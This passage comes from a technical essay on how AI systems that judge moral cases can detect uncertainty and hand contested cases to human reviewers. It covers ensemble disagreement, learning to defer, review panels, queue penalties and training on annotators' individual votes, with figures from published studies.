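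There may be no true function to find, because some moral cases may be indeterminate and because a description may leave out a detail that matters, so that two cases with identical descriptions deserve different verdicts. Even if a true function exists, the class may not contain it. Suppose someone secretly reads a missing woman's letters to find her before she harms herself, and one of her secrets comes out. She gave no permission and the reading hurt her, so all four functions in the letters example return "wrong" and the system decides the case without asking. Many people would call the reading acceptable because of the emergency, but none of the four functions accounts for emergencies.

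A designer could aim for something more modest than moral truth, such as the verdicts of a particular ethics committee. If the committee is consistent, there is probably a function that matches its verdicts. The guarantee is then only that the system agrees with the committee.

The rule also assumes that the labels are correct, and a single wrong one can make it fail. Suppose harm alone determines whether a case is acceptable, and an annotator mistakenly labels as "acceptable" a case in which the writer gave permission but was hurt. That label eliminates the harm and "either" functions. The remaining permission and "both" functions classify all such cases as acceptable, so the system will repeat the annotator's mistake without abstaining.

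El-Yaniv and Wiener (2011), in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, extended the method to noisy labels and to classes that don't contain a perfect function. Their system keeps every function whose error on the labels is within a tolerance of the lowest, and abstains wherever any two of these functions disagree. With high probability, it performs exactly as well as the best function in the class on the cases it decides. If that function errs on 8% of those cases, so does the system. If the annotators share a prejudice, the best function has probably learned it.

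The required tolerance is

4 √( 2 [ d ln(2em/d) + ln(8/δ) ] / m )

where *d*, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the class is. For *d* = 10, 10,000 labels and δ = 0.05, it comes to 0.54. The system would have to keep functions that are wrong more than half the time, and would probably abstain on almost everything. A million labels reduce the tolerance to about 0.07. Moral datasets are rarely that large, and the classes that neural networks compute are much more flexible, so the theorem is a poor source of actual thresholds.

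Their practical version is more promising. It trains a classifier as usual, then trains it again with the new case added under the opposite verdict and weighted so heavily that the classifier has to fit it. If the second classifier fits the original labels almost as well as the first, the labels don't settle the case and the system abstains. With the century-old letters, the labels would fit perfectly either way. El-Yaniv and Wiener tested this method on six medical datasets with linear classifiers. On five, it produced better risk-coverage curves than the usual measure, distance from the decision boundary, and on the sixth the curves were about the same. The method needs at least one extra training run per case, and a large network might memorise whichever verdict it is given, so a designer would have to restrict how much the network can change.

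An ensemble of five models also contains only a tiny part of the set that the guarantee requires. Its members still cannot all agree on a mistaken verdict if at least one of them gives the correct one. That is a good reason to prefer models trained to differ over copies with different seeds. But nobody can check whether this condition holds when the correct verdict is unknown.

### Systems that learn by asking

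So far the labels have been fixed before the system starts work, but a system can also learn from the answers it gets when it abstains. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduced a framework for this kind of learning, in which the learner must either answer each case accurately or abstain. When it abstains, it receives information about the correct answer. A good learner limits the total number of abstentions.

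For a finite class and reliable answers, the learner keeps every function that fits the answers so far and asks when those functions disagree. Each answer eliminates at least one function, so a class of four needs at most three questions. In the letters example, two are enough. Li, Littman and Walsh designed the framework for settings in which the learner's actions affect which examples it sees. It suits moral systems better than a guarantee about cases drawn from a fixed distribution, because users may change what they ask once they have seen the system's verdicts.

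In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda apply a similar idea to agents that imitate a human mentor. Their agent gives each possible policy a weight, which rises or falls according to how well the policy predicted the mentor's past actions. It ranks the policies by weight and keeps each policy whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that policy and all those ranked above it. The agent can ask the mentor when the policies it keeps disagree.

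Suppose the weights are 0.60 for a policy based on harm, 0.25 for permission, 0.10 for "either" and 0.05 for "both". With α = 0.2, the agent keeps harm and permission, since permission's share of their combined weight is 0.25/0.85, or about 0.29. It would then ask about the dead writer's letters. With α = 0.3, only harm remains, so there is no disagreement to make the agent ask. With α = 0.05, all four remain. A lower α makes the agent resemble the mentor more closely, but the agent also keeps asking for longer.

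With weights, one surprising action doesn't eliminate a policy, so this approach can cope with a mentor who is sometimes inconsistent. It also doesn't have to assume a moral truth, because it only tries to match what a particular person would do. But the agent will copy that person's mistakes, and on the teenager's messages it will take whichever side the mentor takes.

### Two applied studies

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, tested abstention on common datasets for predicting reoffending, income and credit. They typically trained 101 models on random resamples of the data and measured "self-consistency", the chance that two randomly chosen models agree about a person. If B₀ models give one verdict and B₁ the other, out of B in total, it is

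1 − 2B₀B₁ / [ B(B − 1) ]

The rule was to abstain when the agreement score was below 0.75, so at least 87 of the 101 models had to agree. With five models, the same threshold would require all five to agree, because a 4–1 split scores only 0.6.

On the reoffending data, nearly a quarter of the people had a self-consistency of about 0.5, so their predictions were practically coin tosses. The system would have abstained on almost half of all the people in that data. On the income data, the average error was close to 40% on the cases where the system abstained and 8% on those it decided, compared with 17% for a single model. With Chow's costs of 10 for an error and 2 for an abstention, abstaining on the cases with 40% error would have been well worth it.

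Cooper and colleagues also tried averaging models within groups, then comparing the group averages. The system abstained less often, but its error on the income cases it decided rose to 14%. For moral cases, averaging could also hide rival principles within each group, as it did in Kirsch's grouped classifiers.

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 medical image classifiers, 50 for each combination of dataset and network design. Each set of 50 differed only in the random starting weights of the final layer. The share of images on which they were not unanimous ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasounds. The ultrasound dataset had only 546 training images, so the highest figure may mostly reflect a shortage of data.

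They then required unanimity among two, five or ten models. The ensembles decided fewer cases but were right more often on those they decided, and two ensembles usually agreed with each other more than two single models did. But all the models misclassified some images in the same way, most noticeably among the chest X-rays, so no agreement check could find those mistakes.

A designer can use labelled data to check whether models make the same mistakes. Lockfisch and colleagues cite a result that, in a well-calibrated ensemble, two independently trained models disagree about as often as one of them errs. If two models each err on 8% of held-out cases but disagree on only 2%, they probably share most of their errors. The designer also has to repeat the check after changing models. When Lockfisch and colleagues moved to a larger network, predictions for 31% of the ultrasound images switched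 between unanimous and divided, although accuracy improved by only 4.4 percentage points.

When models disagree, a system can also use a default instead of asking a person. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* found that similarly accurate models agreed considerably more often on data from Catalan prisons than in the theoretical worst case. It recommends giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of these models assigns. This works because the lowest score clearly favours the prisoner. Moral verdicts often have no comparable default, since calling it acceptable to read the letters favours the reader over the writer, and calling it wrong does the opposite.

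### Unequal effects on groups

A single threshold can affect some groups more than others. In Cooper and colleagues' income data, the system abstained more often on men than on women. They rarely saw large differences of this kind, and they argue that sending more of one group's cases to human reviewers is better than giving that group less accurate and more arbitrary verdicts. This seems right if reviews are quick and competent. But if reviews take weeks or expose a family's private affairs to strangers, the group reviewed more often bears more of that burden.

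Abstention can also make errors on the decided cases less equal between groups. On mortgage data from New York, it reduced the false-negative rate from 10.1% to 3.3% for Hispanic or Latino applicants and from 9.4% to 2.2% for everyone else, but the gap between the two groups grew from 0.7 to 1.1 percentage points.

Abstention can even increase a group's error rate. Suppose a system judges privacy cases from two communities, and in the smaller one, relatives customarily read each other's letters. Hardly any annotators come from that community, and the models have all learned the larger community's norms. They therefore often agree on verdicts that members of the smaller community would reject.

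| | Cases | Errors without abstention | Cases flagged | Errors among the flagged | Error rate on decided cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger community | 900 | 90 (10%) | 100 | 70 | 2.5% |
| Smaller community | 100 | 30 (30%) | 30 | 5 | 36% |
| Both | 1,000 | 120 (12%) | 130 | 75 | 5.2% |

The overall error rate falls by more than half, but the smaller community's rises from 30% to 36%. The system flags the smaller community's cases more often, but it would have judged most of those cases correctly. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues found the same pattern in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2021), where abstaining more often raised average accuracy but could lower it for some groups.

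A designer can detect whether the rule works worse for a smaller community only by measuring coverage and selective error separately for each group, using labels from people who know that group's norms. Lowering the disagreement threshold for the smaller community would catch few of the remaining errors, because the models agree on them. Adding that community's own judgments to the training labels is more likely to help.

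## Handing a flagged case to people

A case can reach a person because a disagreement score exceeds the threshold, because a learned rule predicts that the person will judge it better than the model would, or because the model outputs a request for help.

| Route | When the case goes to a person | Extra data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside score | Several models disagree, or are too unsure | None |
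| Learned deferral rule | The reviewer is more likely than the model to match the correct label | Reviewers' verdicts on labelled cases |
| The model's own request | A language model chooses to escalate | None |

### Learning when to defer

An outside score does not account for who will review the case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) pointed out in *Predict Responsibly* that a reviewer may be even worse than the model at cases that are hard for the model. In their example, a program is unreliable at detecting melanomas that lack pigment, but the doctor is worse, so the program should give its own verdict, however uncertain. If the doctor is biased against some group of patients, a less biased program should refer fewer of that group's cases to the doctor.

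They called their method learning to defer. Training minimises the error of the whole system:

Σ [ (1 − s) · (model's loss) + s · (reviewer's loss) ]

Madras and colleagues found that letting a model either decide a case or pass it to a reviewer made systems more accurate, fairer or both, even when the reviewer was biased or inconsistent. They simulated the reviewers because data on real decisions were hard to get.

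Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that the best rule, if reviews carry no penalty, is to defer when the reviewer is at least as likely as the model to match the label. They implemented this rule by giving the classifier an extra output, "defer", which training rewards whenever the reviewer was right. Suppose "acceptable" has a 70% chance of being the correct label and the reviewer is right 80% of the time. After ideal training, the outputs are 0.7/1.8 for "acceptable", 0.3/1.8 for "wrong" and 0.8/1.8 for "defer", so the system defers because that output is the largest.

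A designer could instead train the classifier alone and then compare its confidence with an estimate of the reviewer's. Mozannar and Sontag give an example where this fails. The reviewer judges one of two groups of cases perfectly, and the classifier can only separate cases with a straight line. When the classifier is trained alone, it tries to fit both groups and fails at both. Training it jointly with the deferral rule lets it leave the first group to the reviewer and learn the second. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes later methods that choose among several experts or defer to a population of them.

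All of this requires a correct label, which is a problem for contested cases. Suppose people split 60 to 40 in favour of letting a parent read a teenager's messages, and the label is the verdict of a randomly chosen person. A model that returns "acceptable" matches the label 60% of the time. A reviewer from the same population matches it only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), so the rule leaves the case with the model. The same happens with every uneven split, because a reviewer who sometimes sides with the minority will match the label less often than the majority verdict does. The rule treats the reviewer as another forecaster, although the purpose of asking was to let people decide.

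The designer could define the correct label as whatever the responsible committee decides. The committee then always matches the label, so the system's only reason to decide a case itself is to save the committee's time. Madras and colleagues prove that learning to defer is equivalent to ordinary abstention when the reviewer's loss is the same on every case, so the system is again comparing the model's chance of error with the penalty for requesting a review.

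Data on reviewers are more useful for deciding whom to ask than whether to ask. If relatives in a small community usually read each other's letters, a learned rule could send that community's cases to reviewers who know the custom. But the rule handles gaps in the data no better than the ensemble's members do. Two deferral rules can fit every past review and still differ on the century-old letters. It seems best to use the outside score to decide whether to ask, and the reviewers' records to choose who answers.

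### When the model asks for help

A language model can simply decline to decide a case. The evidence on whether models do so at the right times is mixed, and most of it comes from models much weaker than today's best.

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave models and people 14 choices between two patients who both needed the one available kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. About 17% of people's answers went against the majority choice, compared with 0.2% to 6% of models' answers, depending on the model. When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, people used it in most scenarios, but the models rarely did. Replacing the coin with "both patients deserve the kidney", "neither patient deserves the kidney", "both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference for most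 models.

The researchers then fine-tuned four open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. The models had never chosen the coin before. After training they often did, but at the wrong times. More than 60% of their indecisive answers came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had been indecisive. For comparison, if people chose the coin 30% of the time, a model that chose it at random 25% of the time would misplace 70% of its coin flips and miss 75% of theirs. Some mismatch was unavoidable because the prompts did not identify the person whose choice the model had to predict. But training a model to express doubt more often evidently does not ensure that it does so in the right cases.

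DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, seem to find the opposite. In dilemmas from the Moral Machine survey, the models first predicted which group a person would want a self-driving car to save. A second prompt then asked whether to implement that prediction or escalate to a human. Six models escalated between 68% and 100% of the dilemmas. A hint about the prediction's likely accuracy made little difference for most of them.

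These rates are weaker evidence that the models recognise moral uncertainty than the paper suggests, because several of the models also escalated readily when predicting hotel cancellations or loan approvals. For two of them, the estimated accuracy at which they would escalate only half the time was above 100%. Qwen3.5-9B is better evidence, because it usually preferred to act on ordinary tasks but escalated about 70% of the moral dilemmas. However, its predictions on those dilemmas were right only 52% to 61% of the time, so it may have been responding to its poor accuracy. Also, if a model escalates every dilemma, its escalations can't be used to tell hard dilemmas from easy ones.

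In a third study, *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave four models a person's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles the person would prefer. The ranking often did not settle the question. The models nearly always chose the bundle containing the best single item, even against a bundle of 20 others, and seldom said that they were making an assumption. When they could write code, they built the assumption into the program. These questions have checkable answers and involve no morality, but a model could make the same mistake with the century-old letters by assuming that only harm matters and returning "acceptable" without mentioning permission.

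### How the prompt changes the answer

Differences between models cannot fully explain the conflict between the kidney and Moral Machine results, because both studies tested Llama 3.3 70B, which escalated at least 97% of the Moral Machine dilemmas. But the studies offered different choices. Flipping a coin leaves the kidney decision to chance, while escalating leaves the decision to a person, and someone could reasonably object to the first and welcome the second. The coin was also a third option alongside the two patients, whereas escalation was one of only two answers to a separate question.

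In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much such details can matter by adding "Unknown" as a third option to true-or-false logic problems that had definite answers. Three commercial models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" had almost the same effect. One model's output described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty.

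When the researchers removed the "Unknown" option and asked again about the problems on which the models had abstained, the models answered correctly about 66% of the time. The researchers take this as proof that the models could have answered, but guessing alone would get 50%, and a model that knew a third of the answers and guessed the rest would do about as well. The models also chose "Unknown" more often on longer problems and on problems that had no answer, so their abstentions carried some information. The "Cerulean" result is harder to explain away.

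The effect was small on ordinary multiple-choice questions and weaker in larger models, and Ling and colleagues tested no moral questions. The effect also doesn't explain the kidney result, since an extra option should have made the models more indecisive there too. Given the study, though, it is unsafe to compare abstention rates from two different prompts. Hosseini and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they offered the option "there is not enough information to decide". It helped Gemini 2.5 Pro notice unanswerable questions, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet began choosing it for answerable ones.

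A designer who wants to rely on a model's escalations should therefore test the exact prompt on clear and contested cases, then repeat the test with a meaningless option added. If the model escalates 95% of contested cases and 93% of clear ones, its escalations are almost useless. Rates of 40% and 5% would be much more informative, even though the model would escalate fewer cases.

Training can improve how a model weighs costs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B to read an accuracy figure from the prompt and calculate the expected cost, and it then made the right choice almost every time on ordinary tasks. Without the figure, it made one up, typically between 75% and 85%, and chose correctly about 84% of the time. Moral cases don't come with an accuracy figure. An ensemble could supply one from its error rate on held-out cases with similar scores, but ordinary software could then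 compare that figure with the threshold, and the model would not need to decide whether to hand the case to people.

### Who reviews the case

One reviewer is enough when only the wording is unfamiliar, as in the case of snooping described in technical jargon. A contested case needs more than one, because if people split 60 to 40, a single reviewer gives the minority's verdict 40% of the time, and no one reading that verdict can tell that another reviewer might have disagreed.

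When people split 60 to 40 on a case, the majority of a three-person panel gives the minority's verdict 35% of the time, only slightly less often than a single person would (40%). A panel is more useful because its members often disagree, which suggests that the case is contested. At that split, 72% of three-person panels and 91% of five-person panels will divide. False alarms are less common, since a three-person panel divides 14% of the time when 95% of people agree.

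Sending every flagged case to a panel takes a lot of work. The looser threshold in the earlier example flagged 220 cases, of which 30 were hard. Having three people review each one takes 660 reviews. If one person handles the clear cases and calls in two colleagues for the hard ones, it takes 280. But a first reviewer with a firm opinion about a contested case may close it as clear. It helps to ask that person both what the verdict should be and whether informed people would disagree with it. A second reviewer should also check a random sample of the closed cases.

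When the panel disagrees, its members should first check whether they read the case the same way and assumed the same facts. One may assume that the dead writer left no relatives, while another assumes there is a grandchild. If they still disagree, adding reviewers will measure the split more precisely but won't resolve it. The decision should then go to whoever is accountable for it, along with the votes and the reasons on each side. For the archivist's box, that might be the archive's trustees, who can keep the box sealed while they decide.

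### What to show the reviewers

Reviewers need the full description and a way to obtain missing facts. It is less clear whether they should see how the models or their colleagues voted. Chen and colleagues found that seeing a split made people more likely to change their verdicts or lose confidence. They also tested the effect of other people's certainty. Their 2,159 participants each judged two dilemmas, then judged them again after seeing how Reddit users had divided, how certain each side was, both, or, in the control group, neither.

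People who learned that they were in the minority changed their verdict or lost confidence 27.3% of the time, compared with 7.9% for those in the majority. Seeing only how certain each side was had a smaller effect overall. Judgments weakened 18.5% of the time when people's own side was the less certain one, and 5.3% of the time otherwise. But among people who were not already at maximum confidence, about 26% became more confident after seeing either the split or the certainty, compared with 8.6% of the control group.

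When participants saw both kinds of information, those in the majority were less likely to waver if their own side was at least as certain as the other (4.0% versus 11.7%). Relative certainty made no clear difference for those in the minority. None of the displays contained an argument or a new fact about the dilemma, and the experiment could not show whether anyone's judgment improved.

The participants saw other people's opinions, so a panel of models may have a larger or smaller effect. It is safest for each reviewer to record a verdict, a confidence level and a reason before seeing anyone else's. The system can then show the considerations behind the disagreement, for example that some models relied on harm and others on permission. These give a reviewer more to think about than a count such as "three models to two". If reviewers change their minds, the system should keep both verdicts,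 because the first ones are better evidence of how people divide when they judge independently.

### When the verdict becomes a training label

Suppose one reviewer decides that reading the dead writer's letters is acceptable, and the developers add that verdict to the training data. Of the four functions that fitted the old labels, only the harm and "both" functions still fit. If the reviewer had said "wrong", only the permission and "either" functions would. Either way, the models no longer disagree about the letters. They have learned one reviewer's verdict, and the next such case will go through without a flag, so no second reviewer will have the chance to object.

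Labels on flagged cases also have the most influence. The trading experiment by Baines and colleagues showed that a small share of unambiguous labels can change a model's choices in many other cases, so careless reviews could do damage well beyond the cases the reviewers saw.

The alternative is to record how people split on the case. The table assumes that half the models start with the harm function and half with the permission function, each fully confident. It also assumes that every model fits the new label after retraining. Uncertainty is in bits.

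| What the developers add for the letters | Probability of "acceptable" | Between-model | Within-model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in half the models, 0 in the rest | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One reviewer's "acceptable" | 1 in all | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority of a 6–4 vote | 1 in all | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All ten votes | 0.6 in all | 0 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Disagreement between models falls to zero in every row after the first. Total uncertainty stays high even with all ten votes, so a system that uses that score will keep referring the case to people.

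*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) defends this kind of training in general, arguing that when people genuinely disagree, the spread of their votes is the correct target. With only a few votes, that spread is unreliable. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) compares training on the averaged votes with training on individual votes, either each in turn or one drawn at random in each pass through the data. On a set of photographs, the methods did equally well when the full spread of votes was available, but using individual votes did better when there were few. Whether this also holds for moral cases is unknown, but keeping the raw votes takes almost no effort and allows any of these methods to be used later.

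Sometimes a single label is right. If the archive's trustees adopt a rule on old letters, the system should follow it without asking every time. Developers should store the rule as a policy, with a date and an owner, so that nobody later mistakes the models' agreement for evidence that the moral question is settled.

Another problem is that reviews supply labels only for the cases that the system passes on. If it is wrongly confident about some kind of case, it decides those cases itself and never receives the corrections. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, address this by having the system assume the lowest accuracy that is still plausible given the reviews so far. For each level of confidence, after *n* reviews that all found the model right, that figure is

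e^(−φ/n), with φ = ln T + ln ln T

where T is the number of rounds, each with at most one case, that the system expects to run. For 10,000 rounds, φ is about 11.4. Ten correct answers then justify assuming an accuracy of only 32%, and the system needs 52 to reach 80%. This is suitably cautious, but it treats every reviewer as infallible and pools all cases with the same level of confidence. A run of correct verdicts on ordinary snooping could therefore persuade the system to decide the dead writer's letters. Sending a random share of confident cases to new reviewers is a simpler protection, and it also catches mistakes on cases where the system has already stopped asking.

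### Queues and cases that cannot wait

Reviews take time, so each flagged case delays the ones behind it. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies platforms that must decide which posts to send to human moderators. Its method balances the harm from unreviewed posts, the harm from a longer queue, and the value of the labels that reviews provide.

Saketos and colleagues derive a threshold for asking reviewers that rises with the backlog. If reviewers finish a case in a given round with probability μ, and each waiting case adds a penalty of *h* per round, then adding a case to a queue of *b* cases increases the total waiting penalty by *h*(*b* + 1)/μ, ignoring later arrivals. With the earlier penalties of 10 for an error and 2 for a review, and with *h* = 0.1 and μ = 0.5, adding a case when nine are waiting increases the waiting penalty by 2. The total penalty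 for asking is then 4, so the system asks only when its chance of error exceeds 40%. With 14 cases waiting, the threshold reaches 50%, and the system stops asking because the likelier of two verdicts cannot have more than a 50% chance of being wrong.

This may be sensible for the exam questions on which Saketos and colleagues tested their method. For moral cases, however, it has an unwelcome result: on a busy day, the system decides the closest calls by itself. Penalizing the system for taking sides in a dispute would delay the point at which this happens. It would be better for reviewers to take the urgent cases first and leave those that can wait a month, such as the case of the dead writer's letters.

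Other cases are urgent. In the earlier example, someone wants to read a missing woman's letters to find her before she harms herself. While the case sits in a queue, nobody reads them, which has the same effect as the verdict "wrong". Suppose each hour of delay adds a 1% chance of death, and the designer assigns a death a penalty of 1,000. The average penalty for an hour's wait is then 10, the same as for a mistaken verdict, and waiting could easily be worse than reading the letters without good reason. The system should call someone at once. If nobody answers, it should follow an emergency rule that people approved beforehand and have them review the result afterwards.

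A donated kidney is usable for a day or two at most, so a panel that cannot choose between two patients may leave both without it. Hospitals need a tie-breaking rule, such as a lottery, before the organ arrives. The Moral Machine dilemmas allow even less time. Nobody can make the decision once a car is about to crash, so a model that escalates 100% of these dilemmas still leaves the car without an instruction. People have to decide in advance what the car should do, even in cases where they disagree with each other.

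## Testing the score in models trained on labelled cases

Any plan for whom to ask, and how quickly, depends on the system flagging the right cases. The most direct test is to check, using cases that many people have already voted on, whether models are more uncertain about the ones where voters disagreed.

### The ETHICS test

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI with Shared Human Values*, ran this test on moral cases. Their dataset, ETHICS, has more than 130,000 labelled examples. Some came from the same Reddit forum that Chen and colleagues later used, where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. For the main dataset, Hendrycks and colleagues kept only posts with at least 100 votes and at least 95% agreement on the verdict. They then collected about 1,000 more posts on which each verdict got 40% to 60% of the vote, and tested whether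 they could use a model's uncertainty to distinguish these from the clear ones.

| Model | Accuracy on everyday moral cases | AUROC | Split posts flagged if it flags 20% of clear ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 88.5% | 58% | about 29% |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.4% | 69% | about 44% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 85.1% | 56% | about 26% |

The last column assumes that the scores for clear and split posts follow two bell curves of the same width. Under that assumption, if 50 of 1,000 cases are hard, RoBERTa-large would flag 22 hard cases and 190 clear ones, so about one flag in ten would be correct. Real use would probably be even harder, because the test left out every post where agreement was between 60% and 95%.

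These scores came from single models, so they don't show whether several models would have disagreed about the split posts. The models were also never trained on labels that recorded disagreement. Before training, Hendrycks and colleagues removed the low-agreement posts and any short scenario on which fewer than four of five workers agreed. They also avoided asking writers about divisive topics such as mercy killing. Any uncertainty therefore had to come from something other than labelled disagreement, and some of it came from irrelevant wording. A smaller model, BERT-base, gave a 55% chance that it was clearly wrong to advise "Lauren" to be sterilised to improve the gene pool. Changing the name to "Ruth" lowered the figure to 46%.

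RoBERTa-large was the most accurate of the three models and the best at detecting split votes, which hints that more accurate models might detect them better. Three models are too few to establish that. Newer models seem to have no published scores on this test, so the figures are best read as a record of how older models performed.

### Eight classifiers and two sets of images

More recent evidence on disagreement among trained models comes from images. Singh and Pakrashi tested the eight classifiers described earlier, which came from three families of network design, on 10,000 photographs from the CIFAR-10H dataset and 3,572 faces from the FER+ dataset. For single models, the rank correlation between uncertainty and human disagreement was 0.24 to 0.35 on the photographs and 0.41 to 0.55 on the faces.

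They also counted how often the models and the annotators were each unanimous. For the faces, the counts were:

| | Models agree | Models disagree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People agree** | 815 | 186 | 1,001 |
| **People divide** | 1,195 | 1,376 | 2,571 |
| **Total** | 2,010 | 1,562 | 3,572 |

A system that asked a person whenever the eight models disagreed would flag 1,562 faces. People divided on 1,376 of these, or 88%, but flagging faces at random would have been right 72% of the time. The system would also catch only 54% of the 2,571 faces that divided people. The 1,195 it would miss are the 33.5% of all faces mentioned earlier.

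The models disagreed about only 1,646 of the photographs. People were divided on 85% of those, compared with 64% of all the photographs. Model disagreement identified 22% of the photographs that divided people.

A yes-or-no flag also has an AUROC, if ties count as half. It is about 67% for the faces and 57% for the photographs, similar to the range in the ETHICS test. On the faces, the system would flag 54% of the divisive images and 19% of the others. These rates are close to those at the looser threshold in the earlier example, where hard cases were rare and only about one flag in seven was correct.

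Requiring high confidence helped only partly. On the 49% of faces where the models' average confidence was above 0.95, the models hardly ever disagreed, but human disagreement was still 0.156 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.247 for all the faces. Ordinary accuracy figures would not reveal the problem, because the models returned the label most people had chosen on 1,092 of the 1,195 faces that the flag missed.

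Because a single dissenting vote counts as division, annotators who slipped at random 2% of the time would make 64% of the photographs look divisive. The faces had far fewer annotators each, so slips alone could explain the 72% only if they happened about 12% of the time. The dissenting votes also tended to fall on related labels, such as "deer" and "horse" or "sadness" and "neutral", whereas carelessness would scatter them. Much of the division is therefore probably real, especially on the faces, but some of the misses matter less than they appear to in the table.

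These correlations and percentages shouldn't be carried over to moral cases. A blurred photograph shows either a cat or a dog, and a sharper picture would settle which. There is usually also a fact about what a person felt when they made a facial expression. But people can disagree about whether a parent should read a teenager's messages even after they know every relevant fact. Moral classifiers also read text, and their pretraining may have included arguments on both sides.

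The classifiers were unanimous because each training image had a single label. Moral cases also have a single label when developers keep only the majority verdict, and adding more classifiers trained on such labels will not fix the problem.

### Training on all the votes

The obvious remedy is to keep the individual judgments. In *SCRUPLES*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021) kept about 627,000 judgments on 32,766 anecdotes from the same Reddit forum. Half the anecdotes had at least eight judgments. They also wanted to resolve an ambiguity in ordinary classifiers. A probability of 0.5 for "wrong" could mean that half of people will choose "wrong", or that everyone will agree but the model is uncertain which verdict they will choose.

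Their solution changes the model's last layer so that it produces a positive number α for each verdict instead of a probability. Together, the αs describe a distribution over the share of people who would choose each verdict. The average predicted share for "wrong" is its α divided by the sum of the αs. A larger sum means the model is more sure of that share.

| α for "wrong" and "acceptable" | Average share for "wrong" | Chance that the true share is 40–60% | Meaning |
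|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20 | 50% | about 80% | People will divide |
| 1, 1 | 50% | 20% | Any split is equally likely |
| 0.1, 0.1 | 50% | about 4% | People will mostly agree, on an unknown verdict |

The loss compares these distributions with the actual vote counts. If *y* of *n* people chose "wrong", the model assigns that result a probability of

P(y) = C(n, y) · B(y + α₁, n − y + α₂) / B(α₁, α₂)

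where C(n, y) is the number of ways to choose *y* of *n* people and B is the beta function. Training adjusts the αs to make the observed votes more probable. A 5–5 vote has a probability of 22% if both αs are 20 and 1.7% if both are 0.1. A 10–0 vote for "wrong" has probabilities of 0.2% and 38%. Evenly split votes therefore push the αs up, and near-unanimous ones that the model can't predict push them down.

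This works only if the developers collected several votes per case. With one vote per case, the formula reduces to α₁/(α₁ + α₂). Doubling both numbers doesn't change this ratio, so training can't teach the model how sure to be.

The new layer improved predictions slightly. Lourie and colleagues scored predictions by cross-entropy, a penalty that is lower when the predicted shares are closer to the votes. On the anecdotes, RoBERTa scored 1.046 after training on majority labels and 1.030 with the new layer. They estimated that someone who knew the true share for every anecdote would score 0.742, so the new layer closed about 5% of the gap. It closed about 14% on a second set of short comparisons, such as whether it is worse to hush a toddler's family in a library or to put parsley on a roommate's eggs.

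Most of this improvement seems to come from keeping the votes rather than from the new layer. An ordinary last layer trained on the average vote shares achieved the same cross-entropy on development data (1.027) and was better at predicting the most popular verdict. Cross-entropy depends only on the average predicted share, so it can't show whether the αs separate controversy from the model's own ignorance. Lourie and colleagues illustrate that separation with individual examples. The αs also may not be small for the dead writer's letters, because training adjusts them only on cases that people have voted on.

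### One output per annotator

Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, kept track of which annotator gave each label. Their main test used 27,665 social-media posts, each labelled as hate speech or not by at least three of 18 annotators. In their preferred design, one BERT network processes the post and 18 separate final layers predict the labels of the 18 annotators. Each final layer learns only from its own annotator's labels, but every label helps train the shared network. The uncertainty score for a new post is the share of the 18 outputs predicting "hate" times the share predicting "not hate", so it ranges from 0 to 0.25.

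This design also predicted the majority label slightly better than a model trained on that label directly. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 59.5, compared with 57.3. Training took 22 minutes instead of 21. Training 18 separate models took 158 minutes and reached an F1 score of only 53.5, probably because some annotators had labelled too few posts.

The uncertainty score correlated more strongly with annotators' disagreement (about 0.47) than a single model's confidence or dropout did. It was also useful for flagging errors, averaging 0.049 when the majority prediction was right and 0.170 when it was wrong. Those averages are close to what 17–1 and 14–4 splits among the outputs would give.

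With so few votes, even a perfect predictor's correlation would fall well short of 1, so 0.47 is not as poor as it looks. Suppose half of all cases split people 95 to 5, the other half split them 60 to 40, and the model's score separates the two groups perfectly. The score's correlation with annotator disagreement would be only 0.58 with three annotators per case, and 0.87 with ten.

When a model has one output per annotator, disagreement among the outputs represents disagreement among people. The models in an ordinary ensemble can all agree about the teenager's messages, but about 40% of the per-annotator outputs will differ from the majority, so the case can be identified as contested. The design can also preserve a minority's views. If some annotators come from the community in which relatives read each other's letters, their outputs can reflect that custom, and the system can show that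 they disagree with the majority.

For the century-old letters, however, every annotator's labels have the same gap, and all 18 outputs may fill it with harm because they share a network. Having one output per annotator helps with contested cases that resemble the training data, but much less with data-underdetermined ones.

As an even simpler alternative, Davani and colleagues trained a separate model to predict the amount of disagreement directly from the text, and its correlation was about the same. A designer who only wants to know whether people will disagree may not need to model individual annotators, but doing so is worthwhile if it matters who disagrees.

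### Later work

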